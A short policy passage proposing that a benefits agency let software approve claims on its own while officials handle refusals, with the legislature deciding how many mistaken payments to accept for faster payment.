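A benefits agency could come closer to having claimants' consent by letting software approve claims on its own and leaving refusals to officials. Claimants who get what they asked for will seldom object that a machine made the decision, but the legislature would have to decide how many mistaken payments to accept in exchange for paying everyone else sooner.
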